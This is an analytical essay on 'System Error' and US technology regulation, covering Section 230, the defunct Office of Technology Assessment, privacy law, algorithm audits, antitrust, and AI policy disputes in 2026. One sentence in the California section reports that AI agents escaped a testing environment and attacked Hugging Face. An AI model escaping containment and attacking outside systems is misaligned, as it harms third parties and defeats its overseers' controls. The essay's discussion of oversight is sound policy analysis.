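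Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues instead that Congress, the executive and the courts deliberately promoted internet companies by reducing their legal risks and mostly declining to regulate the new risks those companies created. He calls this "a kind of cobbled industrial policy." He compares the United States with Europe and Asia, where talented programmers worked under less generous laws. Google and Yahoo were so worried about Japanese copyright law that they kept their search servers outside Japan, and a Japanese professor advised his students to publish their software abroad.

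Google supported Chander's research, as he discloses, and clearly stood to gain from his conclusion that other countries should loosen their laws. But his argument helps *System Error* as much as it helps Google, because if countries with the same technology made different laws, the speed of innovation cannot explain the American ones. He also compares the American policy to the way nineteenth-century judges, according to one historian, favored industrialists at the expense of the poor, and he says that Americans must recognize the policy's drawbacks.

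"Vacuum" reasonably describes the lack of a general privacy law, but not Section 230, which Congress wrote and which prevents people like Zeran from suing. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor and former FTC adviser, describes it better in keenon's *How to Reclaim the Internet* when he says legislators created "a regulatory regime that keeps regulation at bay." Weinstein's "oasis" is also closer, if it is understood as something that has to be maintained. The distinction affects the remedy, because Congress can address a missing law by passing one, but it can only change Section 230's legal protection by taking some of it away.

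Inserra argues that taking it away would hurt small companies most. He cites a 2019 estimate from Engine, a group that supports start-ups, that getting a lawsuit dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while a full case can cost hundreds of thousands. A small forum facing three groundless suits a year would pay $90,000 if each cost $30,000, and $900,000 if each cost $300,000. Facebook could easily afford either sum, but the forum might close. Anyone who objects to Facebook's dominance, as Sahami and his co-authors do, should take this seriously. Inserra also expects companies that fear lawsuits to delete a lot of lawful speech, which seems likely, since a platform gains little from defending any single post.

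Some of the other evidence for the law's benefits is weaker. Inserra cites a finding that 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which operate under less protective copyright rules. But music companies also have to license songs from a few powerful record labels, so the gap may have little to do with liability. R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 3* cites an industry association's estimate that repeal would cost investors at least $2.2 trillion. That figure measures the law's value to shareholders, and someone who regards Section 230 as a subsidy would also expect it to be large.

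Even so, the policy did much of what its supporters hoped. Weinstein himself says America's lead in technology is obvious. In AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the Act passed, says government action in the 1990s replaced regulated monopolies with competition and helped American companies expand abroad. He still sees a role for government, and now wants a national commission to coordinate policy on AI, including the protection of children and privacy.

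The benefits of Section 230 do not necessarily justify weak privacy law. Chander argues that strict privacy rules also held back European start-ups, and businesses that sell targeted advertising need data, so an American privacy law would have done some harm to business. But Chander's examples from Japan concern copyright, and the savings Inserra describes come from protection against lawsuits over users' posts. A small forum would keep that protection even if it had to ask its users before selling their data.

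## Whether government can do what the argument asks of it

Even a Congress that wanted to rewrite these laws might not know enough to do it well. Weinstein accepts this but blames politicians. "Our system is failing by choice," he said at the Computer History Museum. In the College Board interview, he said that 25 years of efforts to shrink the government had broken down its sources of scientific expertise, leaving officials dependent on what companies tell them. The American technology industry also spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on political influence, according to AEI's *The Governance of American Innovation*.

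If Weinstein is right, the government's present weakness is a poor reason to leave technology to companies, because politicians could reverse the cuts. But some people think governments are slow and ill-informed by nature, so his claim needs evidence.

### The office Congress closed

The best evidence is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a defunct agency of Congress. According to Farrell and Weyl, *System Error* presents it as the kind of institution to revive. Congress created the OTA in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies before lawmakers voted on them. At the time, members worried mainly about depending on the president's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees had to take advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money."

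A congressional committee usually requested a study, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats decided whether to approve it. The staff then worked with a panel of outside experts and interested groups. Their reports generally described several policies and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. Weinstein wants a similar division of labor, in which experts explain the trade-offs and elected politicians weigh the values.

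In 1983, for example, the office found little scientific evidence that lie detectors work for screening job applicants, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. In 1994 it studied a plan for encryption that the government could unlock. The plan raised the same conflict between privacy and public safety that Reich later saw in WhatsApp.

By 1995 the office had a budget of $22 million and about 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and had promised to cut the legislature's staff. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee as arguing that the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' research questions, could probably take over many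 of the office's duties. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed that September.

Critics also said that some of its reports were biased and that they took too long. The second complaint is serious, because a two-year study is of little use to a committee that votes next month. Delay would be a bigger problem with AI, because the systems under study might be obsolete before the report came out.

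The closure supports Weinstein's claim that the government lost expertise by choice. But the politicians who made that choice had won an election after promising cuts of this kind, so the choice was also fairly democratic. The closure also explains little about the laws of the 1990s. The office was still open while Congress did much of its work on the Telecommunications Act, which passed about four months after the closure. A lack of information doesn't explain Congress's failure to pass an online privacy law either, since the FTC had asked it for one in 2000.

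Reviving the office would be legally simple because Congress never repealed the law that created it. Members would have to fund it and appoint a new board and advisory council. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. Congress has instead built up a similar service in the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency. In 2019, that agency planned to expand its technology staff from 49 analysts to 140.

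That agency produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old office produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, though many were short papers. A revived office would therefore probably give lawmakers independent advice on more subjects. But it could not enforce anything, and most of the authors' remedies depend on enforcement.

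### Milk, privacy and audits

Weinstein uses food safety to show that people notice the burdens of regulation but seldom think about the illnesses that good enforcement prevents. He told The Browser that many of his computer science students assume regulation is bad, so he asks them whether they drank milk that morning, whether it made them sick, and why not.

The example also shows how much work a rule involves. The American standard for Grade A pasteurized milk allows at most 20,000 bacteria per milliliter. Somebody had to choose that number, and inspectors have to take samples and send them to laboratories. Milk is easier to regulate in one respect, because people agree that it shouldn't make them sick. Regulators of social media would have to do similar work while the public disagreed about what counts as harm.

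Privacy law is one of the easier cases. In an October 2021 opinion piece for CNN, *Facebook isn't the only problem*, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein asked Congress to make social media companies disclose what personal data they collect, obtain informed consent to use it, and let people take it to another service. To enforce these rules, a regulator would need engineers who could check whether an app sends data only where the company says it does. In 2019 the FTC's chairman told Congress that about 40 FTC employees worked full time on privacy and data security. Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 staff, for a country with a fifth of the US population.

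A law can reduce the work of compliance for small companies by exempting them. In Harvard Business Review's *Can Big Tech Reform Itself?* (2021), Alison Beard asked Sahami about the complaint that regulation helps large companies, which can afford to comply when their smaller rivals cannot. He answered that California's privacy law applies only to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue or number of customers. A founder knows the rules from the start but does not have to follow them until the company reaches that size.

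This is a good answer if the legal requirements depend on how many people a firm affects as well as on its revenue. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the center of a 2018 scandal, was a small firm, but it had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users.

Audits of algorithms require more expertise. Sahami told Harvard Business Review that engineers learn to maximize a program's overall accuracy, and that a program can score well on this measure while treating a small group badly. Suppose a bank's program predicts which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, and 50 of them belong to a minority group. The program makes wrong predictions for 20 of the minority applicants (40 percent) and 19 of the other 950 (2 percent). It is still right 96 percent of the time. To find the problem, an auditor would have to calculate the error rate for each group, which requires knowing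 who belongs to which group. Banks often do not record this information.

The auditor also needs a definition of fairness to apply, because a program that meets one definition may fail another. Legislators would have to choose the definition or leave that choice to the auditors, which would return a decision about values to experts.

The authors have described two versions of this remedy. In their CNN piece, they call for companies to check their own algorithms for bias and publish the results. Reich told Stanford HAI that independent auditors should do it, especially when public institutions use the algorithms. Self-checks cost the government much less, but they rely on the companies' honesty, and the same CNN piece calls self-regulation a dead end. Reich and colleagues would also require platforms to open their data to outside researchers. This seems a sensible compromise, since universities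 could then do some of the work the government lacks the staff for.

The argument depends on government being able to hire people with technical skills. Weinstein told College Board that the book proposes changes to the civil service, to the staff of elected officials and to the way the executive branch gets scientific advice. Pay is an obstacle, because someone who can audit a recommendation system can usually earn far more by building one.

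### Why Sahami would not break up Facebook

Sahami told an audience at the Computer History Museum that splitting up large technology companies, which many of their critics want the government to do, was not a solution. He argued that breaking up Facebook would make misinformation worse, because many smaller companies would be less able to deal with it. He preferred antitrust scrutiny, which he thought could increase competition by changing how companies behave, as it did at Microsoft.

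His argument about misinformation has some merit, because a large company can spread the costs of moderation over more users. A platform needs software to detect false or dangerous posts, and moderators who understand dozens of languages. But the usual proposal is to split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which would create three very large companies rather than many small ones. The FTC sought this split in court, and in November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the agency because it had not proved that Meta was a monopoly.

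Sahami's view is also hard to reconcile with another of his proposals. In the CNN piece, he and his co-authors want the law to require *interoperability*, which would let a new social network connect to a person's friends on Facebook if that person and the friends agreed. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch with their friends. If this worked, it would produce more small social networks, which is what worries him about a breakup. He could reply that users would choose the new networks that handled misinformation well. But some people would surely choose the ones that removed the least of it, and a law with a size threshold might not apply to those networks until they had grown.

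The Microsoft antitrust case is a reasonable example of what scrutiny can do. In 2000 a judge ordered the company's breakup. An appeals court overturned the order but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Under the settlement that followed, the company had to stop punishing computer makers that promoted rival software, and three outside experts with access to its source code monitored compliance. Some people in the industry think the case made Microsoft more cautious and so left room for Google to grow, but this is hard to prove because the internet was changing the software business anyway. It is clearer that the government was able to supervise a complicated technology company by relying on experts it did not employ.

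Regulators would find that job harder today. Sahami suggested to Harvard Business Review that they look at whether Google uses its platform to promote its own phone, and whether Amazon uses sales data from its marketplace to copy other sellers' popular products. To establish either, an agency would have to examine the company's internal data and understand its ranking system.

### Who would pass the reforms

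Farrell, a political scientist, and Weyl, an economist who worked at Microsoft, call the book's reforms "uniformly thoughtful." In their *Boston Review* essay of December 2021, they object that the book concentrates on better procedures and better-informed legislators but does not explain how a country this divided would adopt the reforms. They think the large reforms are practically impossible under current conditions, because people fight over politics mostly out of fear of what the other side will do with power, and a better-informed government does not remove that fear.

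Their alternative starts with Taiwan. In March 2014, students occupied the national legislature for 24 days to stop a trade agreement with mainland China. Half a million people rallied in support, and a poll found that nearly 70 percent of the population shared the protesters' broad demands. The government gave way and then recruited some of the programmers who had helped the protest, including Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister.

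Taiwan later used Pol.is, an online tool for finding agreement. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's but can't reply, which limits trolling. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements popular across the groups. Taxi drivers and Uber passengers may disagree about whether Uber should operate, for example, but agree that every driver needs insurance. Farrell and Weyl write that nearly half of Taiwan's citizens signed up for its online platforms for civic participation, and that the legislature ratified proposals on subjects as divisive as gig work and gay marriage. They acknowledge that the government has used the platforms for only a small range of issues and that the results do not bind legislators.

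*System Error* also praises Tang. Farrell and Weyl point out that Taiwan's new methods of government came after a mass movement. They suggest that Americans might similarly unite against both Chinese state surveillance and Silicon Valley's power, but warn that such a movement could turn into anti-Asian racism and militarism.

They are probably right that reforms need a political coalition, but Taiwan is weaker evidence that Americans could build one. Taiwan's protesters already had broad public support, and China claims the island as its territory. A movement that defines itself against China might also make regulation less likely, because companies often argue that rules would help China win. At the Computer History Museum, Weinstein called that argument a way of dodging responsibility.

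Three months before the review appeared, Reich had told The Browser that the book's answers were "not a policy blueprint" that would fix everything if only Congress adopted it. He said the authors wanted to start a new conversation about the trade-offs in technology. This is a fair reply to critics who find the proposals incomplete, but it does not really answer Farrell and Weyl, who doubt that Congress would adopt even good proposals. In the same interview, Reich summarized the book as "Reenergizing democratic institutions through the sensible regulation of Big Tech." Farrell and Weyl could reply that he has the order backward, since Congress is unlikely to pass sensible regulation until it has been reenergized.

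Sahami offers a way out of this circle. He told College Board that policies such as privacy rules and retraining for workers who lose jobs to AI are "low-hanging fruit" that both parties would support, and that passing them would show that democracy can handle larger problems. Weinstein proposed nearly the same strategy at the Computer History Museum, and added rules for algorithms that make high-stakes decisions. So Sahami and Weinstein do have an account of political change, though it is thin and has not fared well so far. Privacy was supposed to be easy, but the federal bills failed, partly because of a dispute over state laws that more technical expertise would not have settled.

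### Sahami on AI since 2024

Sahami returned to the shortage of expertise in February 2024, in Stanford News' *Mehran Sahami on AI and safeguarding society*. He welcomed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI but wondered how much of it agencies would carry out. He worried that officials without deep technical knowledge would write well-meant policies whose details "don't mesh with how the technology works." President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which suggests that Sahami could have worried as much about its legal form as about its execution, since a president can cancel an executive order in a day but needs Congress to repeal a law.

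He also suggested a compromise on whether companies should publish their AI models. Publication lets outsiders inspect a model, but it also lets criminals use it. Under his proposal, developers would place models in escrow, where researchers could examine them without the general public getting access. This too would require a capable institution, public or private, to guard the models against theft and decide which researchers to admit. Sahami called democracy "the best tool we have" for bringing the public's different values into such decisions.

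Sahami seems to have said little in public about governing AI since then. Bensen quoted him in September 2026 about the falling number of computer science graduates at Stanford.

### Three tests from 2026

American AI policy in 2026 is a good test of the book's argument, although Sahami and his coauthors do not appear to have used it as one. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that in September, President Trump's adviser David Sacks said it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that public fear was "becoming a panic." Later that month, technology executives joined Trump in Washington for the signing of a voluntary safety pact he called "almost a constitution." KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

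Sahami and his co-authors rejected self-regulation in 2021, but in this case an elected president chose it. They could object that Congress did not vote on the pact and that a signing ceremony with executives gives the public no say. That seems reasonable, but it concerns how Americans make decisions rather than how much their officials know, so an Office of Technology Assessment would have done little to address it.

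The federal government is sometimes willing to intervene. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). The government evidently has the power to stop a product, but writing a rule that prevents a specific harm without affecting other customers takes more knowledge.

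The states have been much more active than Congress. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. That is good evidence that American democracy can still legislate on technology, though it does not show whether the states can enforce these laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to limit state AI laws.

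California then tried to build some of the capacity the authors want. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered work on independent oversight of AI companies and on an emergency shutdown for the most advanced models, with advice from the board on which Reich serves. Reich told Pinney that states can serve as "laboratories of democracy." He had in mind incidents like one in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought a more secure testing environment would be only a "band-aid," and that policymakers needed better ways to measure what AI systems can do.

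The advisers do not work for the companies, so Weinstein's objection to expertise supplied by lobbyists does not apply to them. But the governor appointed them to carry out an executive order, which his successor could withdraw. Critics who accuse the book of replacing one set of experts with another may also see a board of four experts, including one of the book's authors, as proof. The board can only make recommendations, however, and voters can replace the governor who receives them.

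The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder case for the authors' argument. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give the military unrestricted use of the company's AI model, Claude. According to Frontier Voices' *Regulation*, he ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, by which he meant the government buying private data on Americans in bulk and analyzing it with AI. The Pentagon gave the company three days to agree and then designated it a supply chain risk.

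On a simple reading of the book, the Pentagon was right, because a private company had chosen a balance between privacy and security and an elected government disagreed. Reich objects when WhatsApp makes this kind of choice for its users. Yet Reich, Sahami and Weinstein also want people inside companies to judge which customers to serve. Sahami told Harvard Business Review about a dinner where start-up founders discussed when to turn a customer away, and he asked whether a company should want to support white supremacist groups on its platform. Weinstein told The Browser that technology workers should act as a check on whom their companies work with.

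The two cases also differ in that WhatsApp's design binds everyone who uses it, while Anthropic declined to supply a service that the Pentagon could seek from another company. Anthropic's refusal is therefore easier to defend, though less so if only a few companies can build models this capable.

The executive branch was the only part of the elected government involved in this dispute, and other democratic institutions disagreed with it or with one another. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that the appeals ruling still stood. Congress could settle much of the underlying question by deciding whether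 agencies may buy Americans' data and analyze it in this way. The case for democratic governance gives Congress good reason to do so, but offers little guidance on whether a company should yield to the executive in the meantime.
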